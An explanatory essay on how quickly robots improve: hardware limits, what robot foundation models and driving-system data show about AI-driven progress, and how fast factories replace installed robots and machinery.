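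Touch sensors work best near the surface of a robot's finger, where they are also exposed to knocks and scrapes. A thick, soft cover protects them but spreads the pressure, which makes it harder to detect an edge or a slipping object. More sensors give finer detail but require more wiring through the moving joints. Human hands are both sensitive and durable, though human skin repairs itself.

None of Triulzi and Magee's 30 records covers reducers, touch sensors or robot hands, so there is no improvement rate for these parts to compare with the rates for motors and batteries.

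### Why transistors could shrink

For decades, chipmakers improved transistors by making them smaller. This worked because a transistor handles information, and a one or a zero means the same thing however small the transistor is. A smaller transistor also takes up less space on the chip and generally needs less energy to switch.

A robot that lifts ten-kilogram boxes can't shrink in the same way, because the boxes stay the same size. Halving every dimension of a motor cuts its weight to an eighth, but also its torque to roughly an eighth.

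Basnet and Magee's theory includes both this effect and the dependencies between parts. It gives the rate of improvement of a technology J as

K_J = A_J · K / d_J

where K is the growth rate of useful ideas across all science and technology, d_J is the average number of parts a change affects, and A_J measures how much performance gains from a change in size. (For some measures the sign is negative.) If chips and machines draw on the same pool of ideas, and a chip has half as many dependencies and gains twice as much from a change in size, it improves four times as fast. The formula is a theory, and the word counts tested only the part about dependencies.

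### Lower costs and new designs

A part that can't become much more efficient can still become much cheaper. In 1954, silicon solar cells converted about 6% of sunlight into electricity, and common panels now convert a little over 20%. Solar power's cost per watt fell to 0.1% of what it was 70 years earlier, according to research by Doyne Farmer's group that Supply Side Liberal mentions. If higher efficiency cut the cost by a factor of about four, then cheaper materials, better manufacturing and other savings cut it by a further factor of about 250.

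Robot parts can also become cheaper without approaching any new physical limit. Laifual's reducers did, although a shift to smaller gears may explain some of the drop in price.

Solar power is an unusually favourable example, and even its thousandfold fall in cost means one halving every seven years. Farmer's group found that the cost of nuclear power rose while solar power's fell, so room for improvement doesn't guarantee that costs will fall. Factories can mass-produce robots, as they do solar panels, but robots have many more moving parts that depend on one another.

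Reliability can also improve. If a robot has six joints and each runs for an average of 10,000 hours between random failures, one of them will fail about every 1,700 hours. Making each joint last twice as long would halve the number of stoppages, even if the robot became no faster or stronger. By the rule for ball bearings, reducing the load by a fifth nearly doubles their life, so a lighter arm could also be more reliable.

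A new design can avoid a limit altogether. LEDs produce light by a different physical process from incandescent bulbs and didn't share their limits. Incandescent bulbs gave 4.5% more light per dollar each year, while the light from a single LED grew by 36% a year, though the two measures differ. Forecasts of a limit can also be premature. Singh and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Rebecca Henderson, which found that an apparent levelling-off in optical lithography did not last.

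New designs arrive irregularly, so past breakthroughs don't give robots a dependable doubling time. Supply Side Liberal says that a new technology has to be much better than the old one before people switch, because switching is expensive. For a new type of actuator, that expense would include redesigning the gears, electronics and frame around it.

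## What better AI adds to an existing robot

With better software, a robot arm may learn to pick up parts lying at odd angles, or to try again after dropping one, without any new hardware. Developers can release software much faster than manufacturers can redesign an actuator, so software updates are the easiest way for progress in AI to reach robots.

### From camera images to joint movements

Most industrial robots follow a script, so if a car body arrived ten centimetres out of place, a welding robot would miss the joint.

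A robot foundation model is a large pretrained model that developers adapt to control robots in many tasks. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an assessment for Epoch AI, found that every leading company working on the hardest tasks now uses one. The humanoid maker 1X derives movements from a model that generates video, while SkildAI pretrains its models on simulations of many robot bodies. Google DeepMind, Figure and the American start-up Physical Intelligence use vision-language-action models, which Anthropic describes as mapping camera images and an instruction directly to arm motions.

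A model of this kind works in a loop:

- It receives the latest camera images, an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and the current angle of each joint.
- One part of the model, which has already learned from text and pictures, relates the words to the objects in the images.
- Another part generates a short series of target positions for every joint.
- The robot's controllers adjust the current in each motor to reach those positions, and the loop starts again with new images.

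An arm with six joints and a gripper needs seven numbers for each step, so a model controlling it at 50 steps a second has to produce 350 numbers a second. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, introduced in April 2026, combines Google's four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 language model with an 860-million-parameter "action expert" that generates the movements, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

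These models learn new tasks mostly by imitation. A person performs the task hundreds of times by operating the robot remotely, and developers train the model on the recordings. The roboticist Benjie Holson, interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, says that earlier training on text and images gives the model a head start, because it has already learned roughly what a teapot is.

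That head start is not enough to control a robot. In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), Physical Intelligence trained an ordinary vision-language model on a set of household tasks. The model never completed a task, and on average it got 9% of the way through. A model that had first learned from many other robot recordings succeeded 52% of the time after the same training on the household tasks.

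Better language models may still help with planning and supervision, though so far they have helped only a little. A language model that can write software for hours is not necessarily much use for moving a robot arm. Anthropic had language models supervise a vision-language-action model and found that the pair did worse than the robot model alone, although the best supervisors closed most of the gap. The strongest supervisors improved results on tasks that the robot model couldn't do by itself.

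### One update for many robots

A developer can send a better model to many robots at almost the same time. Version 14.2 of Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, went out to about 1.5 million cars in North America, according to *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, Roth's blog analysis of reports from Tesla drivers. Manufacturers would need two and a half years to build that many industrial robot arms at a rate of 600,000 a year.

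Updates have also improved robots at work. One of Physical Intelligence's partners reports, in a post for the company, that three successive generations of Physical Intelligence's models each made robots at customer sites faster and more reliable. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that with the third generation, robots packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse, and a laundry robot from another company worked by itself 92% of the time. The packing company still employs people to step in remotely when a robot gets stuck. All of these figures come from companies with an interest in the results.

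An update can also introduce faults. Roth found that Tesla's version 14.3.2 brought back navigation errors and sudden braking for no reason, which the next version began to correct. A factory would want to check that a robot still makes good parts after each update. If that meant repeating a 50-hour qualification run, the factory could not sensibly install a new model every day.

The robot also needs suitable hardware. Tesla sent version 14.3 of its FSD software to cars with its HW4 computer, according to S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite*. A factory arm needs cameras, a fast computer or network connection, and a controller that accepts commands from outside. Most of the roughly five million industrial robots in use follow scripts, and many lack some of this equipment. AI models can adapt quickly to a robot that has it. Google DeepMind's smallest robot model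 can learn to control a new type of robot within hours from fewer than 200 examples, according to Herald Business' *Google launches Gemini Robotics 2*.

### Task by task in February 2026

Rivière and Denain assessed how well robots could do 14 tasks without a script or a remote operator. For each task, they looked for the best robot of any shape and rated the task on a scale from early research to production. The table shows six of the tasks.

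| Task | Stage | Reliability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied warehouse items | Production | Over 99% | Close to human |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor | Validated in the lab | About 95% | 4 times slower |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in the lab | 75–95% on clothes | 5–20 times slower |
| Inserting small objects precisely | Significant limits in the lab | Often low or unclear | 3–5 times slower |
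| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits in the lab | Nobody had tried the full task | Unknown |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | Only fragments shown | Unknown |

Warehouse picking works because the company can design the workspace to suit the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, handles items ranging from books to bags of sweets in an area that people don't enter, and calls for help with the few it can't manage. The figure of over 99% comes from interviews with roboticists, some of whom thought it might be 99.9%, so it is less reliable than a measured rate.

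Transfer, a robot's ability to handle objects, places or tasks it was not trained on, was rare. A robot from Physical Intelligence could unlock a door with a key, but nobody had shown it opening a different lock. Laundry and tidying were the main exceptions, since the company's models could do both in homes they had not been trained in. Rivière and Denain consider transfer the main obstacle to wider use. A factory that always handles the same parts needs less transfer, but a special-purpose machine will usually do that work better.

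The Chinese battery maker CATL claims faster progress with cables. It uses humanoid robots to plug flexible connectors into battery packs, and says they work at human speed with 99% reliability. Even if that is true, 99% may not be enough. If a pack had ten connectors and each attempt succeeded 99% of the time, about one pack in ten would have at least one failed connection.

Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain argue that long working hours can make up for this, but that is true only up to a point. A robot that is four times slower and works 20 hours a day does as much as a person in five hours. To match a person's eight-hour shift in that time, it can be at most two and a half times slower. On an assembly line, long hours don't help if the robot is the slowest station and holds up the others.

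It is also unclear how much large factories would gain from more dexterous robots. Rivière and Denain note that many manufacturers have already split production into jobs for special-purpose machines and jobs that need human judgement, leaving few purely manual tasks. Smaller firms that can't afford custom equipment might benefit more.

### From the "Robot Olympics" to newer models

In September 2025 Holson proposed 15 everyday tasks as a "Humanoid Olympic Games", with bronze, silver and gold levels. He expected the hardest to take a year or more. Within about three months, Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15 tasks, including opening a lock with a key, spreading peanut butter and washing a greasy pan.

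The company fine-tuned its existing model on less than nine hours of recordings for most tasks. The average success rate was 52%, and on average the robot got 72% of the way through a task. Developers can now produce a first working version of a skill quickly, but these results don't show how long a reliable version would take. The company acknowledged that it had not tried to maximize the success rate.

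Since then, the clearest advance has been in transferring learned skills to new situations. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reported that the company's new model matched specialised models on a range of tasks and could fold laundry on a robot for which it had no folding data. According to The Decoder, it succeeded with shirts 80% of the time, about as often as experienced remote operators did on their first attempts with that robot. Because the training set is so large, though, it is hard to be sure how new a task is to the model.

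Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presented it as controlling a humanoid "from feet to fingertips". In the company's own tests, reported in Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, success depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Hand | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | Five fingers | 92% |
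| Precise insertion | Simple gripper | 89.6% |
| Sorting tools into kits | Simple gripper | 78.9% |
| Closing a rubbish bag | Five fingers | 44% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | Five fingers | 36% |
| Using a dustpan | Five fingers | 32% |

The precise insertion result looks better than most of those Rivière and Denain found in February, but the tests differ, and a failure rate of one in ten is still far too high for a production line. In November, Google DeepMind followed with version 2.5, which Parada (2026) describes in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as improving dexterity, reliability and safety.

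Robots do worse in broader tests, failing about 88% of household tasks according to Stanford's AI Index, as reported by Ticong (2026) in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*. This doesn't necessarily contradict Physical Intelligence's 52%, because success rates depend heavily on which tasks are chosen and how much training a robot gets for each one.

### Tesla's driving record

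Driving is the physical skill with the best long-term data. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) found that time horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were doubling every two to six months, while the time horizon for Tesla's driving system took about 20 months to double.

METR used a different method for driving because there is no set of test drives with a known success rate for each length. It used drivers' reports of how far the system went between disengagements (when the driver takes over). It converted distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, and gave the two kinds of road equal weight.

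If disengagements happen at random and m is the average time between them, the chance of driving for a time t without one is

p(t) = e^(−t/m)

This falls to one half at t = m ln 2, or about 0.69m. For example, driving 150 miles in the city and 150 on the highway takes seven and a half hours. A car that averaged one disengagement over that distance would have a 50% horizon of 5.2 hours.

Drivers choose when to use the system, so they may avoid difficult roads. METR also thought that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, was probably far ahead of Tesla but had not published the necessary data. The 20-month figure therefore applies to Tesla's system and not to the best driving system.

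Newer data suggest that Tesla has sped up. Roth tracked critical disengagements, a narrower category than the one METR used, up to June 2026.

| Version of Tesla's system | Miles per critical disengagement |
|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | 128 |
| 11.4.4 | 208 |
| 12.6.4 | 209 |
| 13.2.9 | 395 |
| 14.2.2.5 | 1,051 |
| Version 14 overall, June 2026 | 1,950 |

Roth calculated a doubling time of about 11.6 months. Most of the acceleration came with version 14. Between version 10.12.2 in 2022 and version 13.2.9, which Tesla released in May 2025, the distance doubled about every 22 months, close to METR's estimate.

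The 12-month figure is fragile because Roth's fit uses only six points and gives about half of the total weight to the last one. That point is an average for all of version 14, so it may include an early release that scored 9,300 city miles on very few drives. Even the figure for a single version varies. For 13.2.9, Fortune (2025) reported about 340 miles instead of 395.

Roth also projected that in about 2031, with a range from 2030 to 2033, Tesla would match the reliability at which Waymo removed its safety drivers. That range seems too narrow, because Roth puts the uncertainty in the distance at a factor of about 100 by 2032, or more than six doublings.

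No one seems to have published a doubling time for manipulation tasks such as grasping, inserting and assembling. Driving may be a poor guide, because a car or mobile robot can be ten centimetres off its path without harm but a hand reaching for a glass can't, and because Tesla has far more vehicles collecting data than any robot maker has arms. Manipulation could still improve quickly from a low starting point. METR found that the time horizon for using a computer through its screen was 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks but doubled at a similar rate.

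Robot researchers also lack a standard test. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that real trials need expensive hardware and someone to reset the scene after each one. RoboArena, a community project, reduces the cost by having volunteers compare pairs of models, and uses the results to give each model a chess-style rating. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* considers this a good fit for robotics, but these ratings have no natural zero, so, like Epoch's index, they can't be used to calculate a doubling time.

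### Why physical learning takes longer

Language models learned from text that people had already written. Robots have no comparable archive, because people don't record the forces in their fingers when they wash a greasy pan. Someone has to create most of the data in real time. A hundred operators, each recording eight hours a day, would need about three and a half years to collect a million hours.

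The number of recordings needed rises quickly as a task gets harder. Google DeepMind trained a robot to lace shoes, and it succeeded 70% of the time on an easy version with 2,000 demonstrations and 40% of the time on a messy version with 3,000. Holson estimates that each step towards generality, such as working with a different table, lighting and sock, takes about ten times as much data. If nine hours of data are enough for one task in one place, two such steps would take 900 hours, or more than 110 eight-hour days.

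Practice on a real robot is also slow. A million attempts to grasp an object, at ten seconds each, would take one robot 116 days without a break and wear out the gears and cables in its gripper. Using more robots would shorten the time, but a developer would have to buy each one. With a coding agent, the developer can run thousands of copies at once, and a failed program breaks nothing.

Factories also need much higher reliability than the 50% that METR uses for its headline measure. If failures happen at random, as in the driving calculation, a robot can work only 1/69 as long with a 99% chance of success as it can with a 50% chance. To reach 99% on tasks it now completes half the time, its horizon would have to grow 69-fold, or about six doublings. The table shows how long that would take at different rates of improvement.

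| Doubling time | Time to go from 50% to 99% | Time to go from 50% to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months, as for software | 2 years | 3 years |
| 12 months, as in Roth's driving data | 6 years | 9 years |
| 20 months, as in METR's driving data | 10 years | 16 years |

These times are only illustrative, since nobody knows the rate for manipulation and developers can concentrate on one task until it works. DYNA Robotics, for example, had a robot fold more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success, or about one failure every five hours. Waymo's history is closer to the slow end of the table. Holson notes that its cars were on the road in 2009 but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

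### More data, practice and simulation

Broad training seems to help. The Toyota Research Institute used 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones to compare a pretrained model with models trained for single tasks. After fine-tuning, the pretrained model did at least as well on nearly every task. Physical Intelligence trained an earlier model on data from about 104 homes and tested it in new ones, where it did almost as well as a model trained on data from the test homes.

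These results show that more varied data improves transfer, but they don't show how much data a factory-ready robot would need. Training computation isn't a reliable guide either. In Epoch AI's data, Google's PaLM-SayCan (2022) used about 3,000 times as much of it as OpenAI's Rubik's cube robot (2019). That computation went into the language model that PaLM-SayCan used for planning, so it is little evidence of how well the robot handles objects.

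Videos of people could provide much more training data than operating robots by remote control. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that robot models become able to learn from such videos as they grow. Tesla and Figure are also training their humanoids on videos of people at work. These videos show how people's hands move but don't measure how hard they press.

Robots can also improve through practice. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence introduced a method in which a robot learns first from demonstrations, then from a person's corrections, and finally from its own attempts. Amin and colleagues at the company report that on some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the amount of work done and roughly halved the failure rate. Halving failures raises a 90% success rate to 95%, but reaching 99.9% would take between five and six more halvings.

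Simulation avoids the delays and wear of training on real robots, because a computer can run many simulated robots faster than real time. It has worked best for movement. SkildAI's model, for instance, can adapt to jammed motors and missing limbs. Simulated grasping carries over to real robots less reliably, because small errors in friction or in how an object bends can determine whether the object slips. Developers can still use simulation to rule out weak models, then test only the better ones on real robots.

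### Remote control, cameras and touch

How far software alone can improve today's robots depends on what limits them. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence argue that the bottleneck is intelligence, not hardware. The best evidence for this view comes from remote control. If a person can make a sandwich by steering a robot's arms, the arms must be good enough for the task, and the robot lacks only the ability to control them itself.

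This argument holds for the tasks operators have done, at the speed and success rate they achieved. It also shows that robots can improve without new hardware. In 2025, Holson estimated from videos that robots trained by imitation were precise to about one to three centimetres, while a good industrial arm can return to a position to within 0.02 millimetres.

But the argument doesn't apply to tasks that operators can't do. Physical Intelligence could not attempt to hang up an inside-out shirt because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve, and its robot could peel an orange only with a metal tool. A successful demonstration also doesn't show that a robot's hand will last through millions of cycles.

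An operator's failure at a task is weaker evidence about what the robot's hardware can do than a success is. Operators usually feel little or nothing of what the robot touches, so they may fail at a task that the same robot hand could do under better control. With practice, a robot can also outperform the operators who taught it, so their performance isn't a firm upper limit.

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks hardware is a large part of the problem. He argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that human skill depends on touch, which today's robot hands mostly lack. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Robot makers have not yet produced jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work, so most robots still use two parallel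 fingers or suction cups.

Brooks also doubts that more data will solve the problem. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers already knew how to record and prepare them for a computer. For speech, they cut the sound into short frames and separated its frequencies before training began. Engineers have no comparable way to record, store and play back touch. Brooks argues that if the data leave out touch, collecting more of the same data won't supply it.

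To show how much touch matters, Brooks cites an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled and dropped matches, and took about four times as long to light one. The experiment shows that touch makes people much faster and surer, but not that the task is impossible without it. She could still feel the rest of her fingers and the forces in her muscles, which many robots can't.

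Holson, who works with Brooks, once shared these doubts. He chose several of his Olympic tasks because he thought they required a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence then completed them with cameras alone. A wrist camera can show rubber fingertips bending or a knife pressing into bread, and the model can infer the force from that. Holson now thinks useful home robots are at least six years away, down from his earlier estimate of at least 15.

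That result weakens Brooks's argument as it applies to these tasks, but the robots failed almost half the time and worked slowly, so it doesn't settle whether cameras can make robots reliable enough for factories. Google DeepMind's light bulb results leave the same question open. Its robot hand unscrewed a bulb 92% of the time, so it can clearly hold and turn one, but it succeeded only 36% of the time when screwing one in. A person would feel whether the threads had caught. Touch sensors might close the gap between the two success rates, but so might more training.

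Brooks predicts that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away, and calls the idea that they will soon replace manual workers "pure fantasy thinking" (quoted in Fortune by Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). CATL's battery line could prove him wrong much sooner if the company's claims about it hold up and the robots pay for themselves. Brooks and Physical Intelligence both have a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and Physical Intelligence sells the models.

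Even if Brooks is right about touch, many factories may be able to keep their robot arms and add a new hand or a force sensor at the wrist. But someone has to buy the new part for each robot, then install and test it, whereas a software update needs no new hardware.

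## How long installed equipment stays in use

A factory that installs a robot arm in 2026 will probably still be using it in the late 2030s. By then the arm's maker may have released several better models, but much of the improvement is embodied progress, which a factory gets only by buying a new machine. How modern factories are therefore depends on how long they keep old equipment and how fast they add new equipment, as well as on how good the newest machines are.

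### Service lives and ages

To estimate the value of the country's capital, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) assumes a service life of 16 years for metalworking machinery, which includes machine tools, and 31 years for factory buildings. The IFR assumes 12 years for industrial robots.

AI chips have shorter lives, at least in company accounts. Alphabet lengthened the life it assumes for its servers from four years to six in 2023, and Meta adopted five and a half years in 2025. Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five in 2025, citing the pace of AI development as a reason.

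The last column of the table shows how long it would take for half of the equipment to be new if the total stayed the same and owners retired a constant fraction each year (one-twelfth for a 12-year life).

| Equipment | Service life | Time until half is new |
|---|---|---|
| AI servers, company accounts | 5–6 years | 3–4 years |
| Industrial robots, IFR | 12 years | 8 years |
| Metalworking machinery, BEA | 16 years | 11 years |
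| Factory buildings, BEA | 31 years | 21 years |

Machines lose much of their value long before factories scrap them. The BEA calculates yearly depreciation by dividing a constant by the service life. For metalworking machinery, the constant is 1.96 and the service life is 16 years, so the rate is 12.25% a year. For factory buildings, the constant is 0.9747 and the rate is 3.1%. These rates are based on studies of second-hand prices. At 12.25% a year, a milling machine loses half its value in just over five years, although it may stay in use for another ten or more.

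These rates imply that if investment stays level, the average dollar of value in metalworking machinery is just under eight years old, and in factory buildings about 31 years old. If investment grows by 2% a year, the ages fall to about seven and 19 years. Counting machines instead of dollars would give higher ages, because an old machine is worth little but still counts as one machine.

Robots in use at the end of 2025 were about five years old on average, judging from the IFR's yearly installation figures and its assumption that a robot stays in use for 12 years. They are younger than machine tools mainly because factories have bought so many robots recently.

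This is even more true of AI chips. Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips doubled about every ten months between 2019 and 2024. At that rate, half of the installed computing power is less than ten months old, even if nobody scraps a chip. Data centres are modern more because they are growing than because they retire old hardware. Old chips can stay useful for a long time. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, said in 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were fully used.

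### Five million robots

Factories installed 603,000 industrial robots in 2025, bringing the number in use to 5.08 million, according to *Peste cinci milioane de roboți lucrează deja în fabricile din întreaga lume*, a report by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 on figures from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). Installations rose 11% and the number in use rose 9%. The IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026) reports that the number in use had more than doubled in seven years. The IFR expects installations of 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which is growth of about 7% a year after 2026.

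Growth was uneven across countries. China installed 354,000 robots, 20% more than a year earlier and 59% of the world total. The United States installed almost 38,500, overtaking Japan, where installations fell 19% to 36,219. Germany installed fewer than 25,000, down 8%. In the European Union, installations fell 11% to 60,500, although the stock of robots reached 712,000, up from 390,000 in 2015.

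Humanoids barely affect these numbers. The IFR counted about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, roughly one for every 700 industrial robots in use. Antena 3 reports that buyers wanted many of them to produce training data, and that carmakers testing humanoids typically have fewer than ten each.

The figure of five million is an estimate, because nobody counts the robots in the world's factories. According to the methods chapter of the IFR's yearbook, *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025), the federation adds up the installations of the past 12 years and assumes that every robot stays in service for exactly that long. Japan's robot association makes its own estimate, which Jurkat and colleagues describe as roughly the sum of ten years of installations.

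There is little evidence for the 12-year figure. In 2000 the IFR and a United Nations commission ran a pilot study with major robot makers, which suggested that the true average was closer to 15 years. The periods over which tax rules let firms write off robots are much shorter, but they are a poor guide to actual use, since a government can shorten them to encourage investment and a factory can refurbish a robot that it has already written off. Germany sets the period at five years for carmakers and six for mechanical engineering firms, and the United States also uses five.

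If robots last 15 years, the IFR's estimate leaves out about half a million working robots that factories installed between 2011 and 2013. But Müller also expects the low-cost robots of recent years to last less than five years, which would make the estimate too high. About 2.3 million of the robots in the IFR's total are more than five years old. If a fifth of those were cheap models that factories have already scrapped, the true stock would be about 460,000 smaller. The two errors could roughly cancel in the total, but they have opposite effects on how many old robots are still in use.

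### Where depreciation of 4–7% comes from

Economists who study robots often need a depreciation rate, and many assume 10% a year. Jurkat and colleagues calculated the rate that the IFR's own figures imply. If R is the stock at the end of a year and I is the number installed during it, the rate in year t is

δ_t = 1 − (R_t − I_t)/R_(t−1)

Daily Guardian's *Global industrial robot use doubles in a decade* reports a stock of 4.664 million robots at the end of 2024. Adding the 603,000 new robots of 2025 would have brought the total to 5.267 million, but the estimate was 5.08 million, so about 187,000 robots, or 4%, dropped out of the count. That is close to the number installed in 2013, as expected, because the IFR's method removes that year's robots in 2025.

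Between 1993 and 2019 the rate averaged 6.9% a year for the world as a whole and 4.0% across individual countries. Both are lower than the 8.3% that one might expect from a 12-year life (one-twelfth), because installations were growing. The robots that drop out come from a year when factories bought fewer of them, while the stock they leave contains the larger purchases made since. If installations grow by a constant fraction n each year, the method gives

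δ = n / ((1 + n)^12 − 1)

The rate is 6.3% with 5% growth and 4.7% with 10% growth. The average across countries is even lower because a country with a few hundred robots counts as much as Germany, and a country that has just started using robots has none old enough to drop out.

The 4–7% range therefore follows from the 12-year assumption and the growth of sales, and is not separate evidence of how quickly robots wear out or how many robots factories scrap. It does show that the common 10% assumption is inconsistent with the IFR's stock figures. Of the constant rates that Jurkat and colleagues tried (5%, 10% and 15%), 5% came closest to reproducing those figures.

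The IFR's figure for the stock of robots in use also doesn't adjust for quality. A robot from 2019 and one from 1993 each count as one unit, as Jurkat and colleagues point out, even if the newer one does work that once took several. The figure therefore understates the capability of robots in places where factories have invested heavily in recent years, relative to places where they have not.

### How quickly new machines take over

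If factories retire a fraction d of their machines each year and the stock grows at a rate g, the machines that were there at the start make up a shrinking share. After one year they are (1 − d)/(1 + g) of the total. After t years the share of new machines is

1 − ((1 − d)/(1 + g))^t

If d is 6%, in the middle of the range above, and the stock doesn't grow, half of it is new after about 11 years. If the stock instead grows by 9% a year, as it did in 2025, half is new after 4.7 years.

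The IFR's 2025 figures for installations and year-end stock are enough to calculate a turnover time without the retirement rate, because the share of old machines falls each year by the fraction of that stock that is new. The table assumes that the 2025 proportions continue.

| Robots | Installed in 2025, as share of stock | Half new after | 90% new after |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 12% | 5.5 years | 18 years |
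| European Union | 8.5% | 7.8 years | 26 years |

China had roughly two million robots at the end of 2024, so the 354,000 it installed in 2025 made up about 15% of its stock. At that rate, half of its robots would be new in only about four years.

The times for 90% are less reliable. The formula treats every machine as equally likely to be retired, whatever its age, so a few very old ones always remain. Under the IFR's assumption, the last of today's robots would be gone in 12 years. The actual time is probably somewhere in between, since factories tend to scrap old machines first but keep some for decades.

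Growth also lowers the average age of the world's robots without modernising existing factories. When a Chinese carmaker opens a plant with 1,000 new robots, the average falls, but the equipment in an older plant in Germany or Japan doesn't change. The 11-year figure is the relevant one for an existing factory of constant size.

All these times are based on every buyer choosing the better machine from its first day on the market. In practice, a new design takes time to win customers, and each installation takes weeks or months to reach full output, so adoption in the early years is slower than the formula implies.

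### How far the average machine lags behind the best

Turnover also determines how good the average machine is compared with the best one on sale. If additions are a share a of the stock each year, the machines of age s make up a share of the stock proportional to e^(−as). If new machines improve at a continuous rate c, a machine of age s is only e^(−cs) as good as the latest. Averaging over all ages gives

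average quality / best quality = a/(a + c)

Here c is ln 2 divided by the doubling time, so for a four-year doubling it is 0.69/4 = 0.17. The table shows the result for three rates of addition. The 6% rate covers replacement without growth, and the 15% rate covers the same replacement plus 9% growth. In the last column, owners add half of the stock every year.

| New machines double in quality every | a = 6% | a = 15% | a = 50% |
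|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 51% | 72% | 90% |
| 4 years | 26% | 46% | 74% |
| 4 months | 3% | 7% | 19% |

The first row best matches industrial arms, whose quality improved by 3% to 6% a year on the IFR's old index. At today's rate of growth, the average arm is roughly three-quarters as good as a new one, so slow replacement does little harm. If robots began to improve as fast as AI models, the average robot would be only 7% as good as the best, and most of the progress would not have reached factories at any given time.

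The low percentages look less bad when converted into years behind the best machine. With a four-year doubling time, an average of 46% of the best matches the best machine of 4.4 years ago, while with a four-month doubling time, 7% matches the best machine of only 1.3 years ago. When each year's machines are eight times as good as the last, the newest few produce nearly all the output. This holds only if the factory can use such machines, and a line limited by its slowest station usually can't.

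In the long run, the average robot in use improves as fast as the best new one, but with a fixed delay. The delay matters most when progress speeds up. Suppose robots have been doubling in quality every 12 years, the robots added each year equal 15% of those in use, and the doubling time suddenly drops to four years. Four years later, the best new robot is twice as good as before, but the average robot in use is only 48% better, compared with 26% at the old pace.

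The economist Wilfred Salter found in *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960) that between 1911 and 1926 the average American blast furnace plant made only about half as much iron per hour of labour as the best plants. The best plants were improving by about 4% a year. At that rate, the formula would give a ratio of one half only if new capacity made up about 4% of the total each year. That is plausible for furnaces that last for decades, although differences in ore and management must account for some of the gap.

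### When it pays to replace a machine

Salter explained why owners keep equipment they know to be inferior. The owner has already paid for the old machine and can't recover that money by scrapping it, so only the cost of running it counts, which covers labour, energy and maintenance. The full cost of a new machine also includes its purchase price. An owner should therefore keep the old machine as long as its running cost is below the full cost of a new one.

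The following figures are invented, but the price of the new cell is close to the examples of complete welding systems given earlier. An old robot cell costs $40,000 a year to run, including the people who look after it, repairs, power and spoiled parts. A new cell that does the same work costs $150,000 to buy and $25,000 a year to run. Spread over 12 years at 8% interest, the purchase comes to $19,900 a year:

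150,000 × 0.08 / (1 − 1.08^(−12)) ≈ 19,900

The full cost of the new cell is $44,900 a year, so the factory should keep the old one, even though the new cell is nearly 40% cheaper to run. A company building a factory from scratch would buy the new cell, because the old design would come to $59,900 a year if it also cost $150,000. This is why the best equipment tends to appear first in new factories.

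Halving the price of the arm, which is a third of the new cell's price, would not change the decision. The cell would cost $125,000, and its full cost would be about $41,600 a year, still more than the $40,000 a year it costs to run the old cell. But if better AI instead halves the new cell's running cost to $12,500 a year, its full cost falls to $32,400 and replacement saves money immediately. Wear on the old cell also favors replacement. If its running cost rises by 3% a year, it passes the new cell's original full cost of $44,900 in about four years, even if new machines don't improve.

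Resale value can change the decision. If the owner could sell the old cell for $30,000 now but only $22,000 next year, keeping it costs another $8,000 in lost value and $2,400 in interest. That raises the total to $50,400, so the owner should sell the old cell and buy the new one. But the old robots will be used in another factory, so they remain in the installed stock.

### Shorter lives or longer waits

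Faster progress makes old machines inferior sooner, which should shorten their lives. George Terborgh, an American economist who advised machinery makers, worked out a version of this in the 1940s. Suppose each year's new model earns its owner m dollars a year more than the previous year's model, through lower costs or extra output. A machine kept for T years falls behind by mT dollars by the end, or mT/2 on average. Spreading its price P over the same period costs P/T a year. The sum of the two is smallest when

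T = √(2P/m)

Ignoring interest and wear, the best time to replace a $150,000 cell with an m of $2,000 is after about 12 years. If progress is four times as fast, m rises to $8,000 and the best time is after about six years. The service life only halves because it is inversely proportional to the square root of m.

Savings on running costs are also limited, because those costs can't fall below zero. Buying a new cell costs $19,900 a year, so replacing an old one that costs $15,000 a year to run would not save money even if the new cell needed no labour, power or repairs. Factories will replace machines much sooner than every ten years only if new ones produce much more and they can sell the extra output. AI chips meet that condition more easily than robot arms do, since a new chip can do several times the work in the same rack with the same amount of power.

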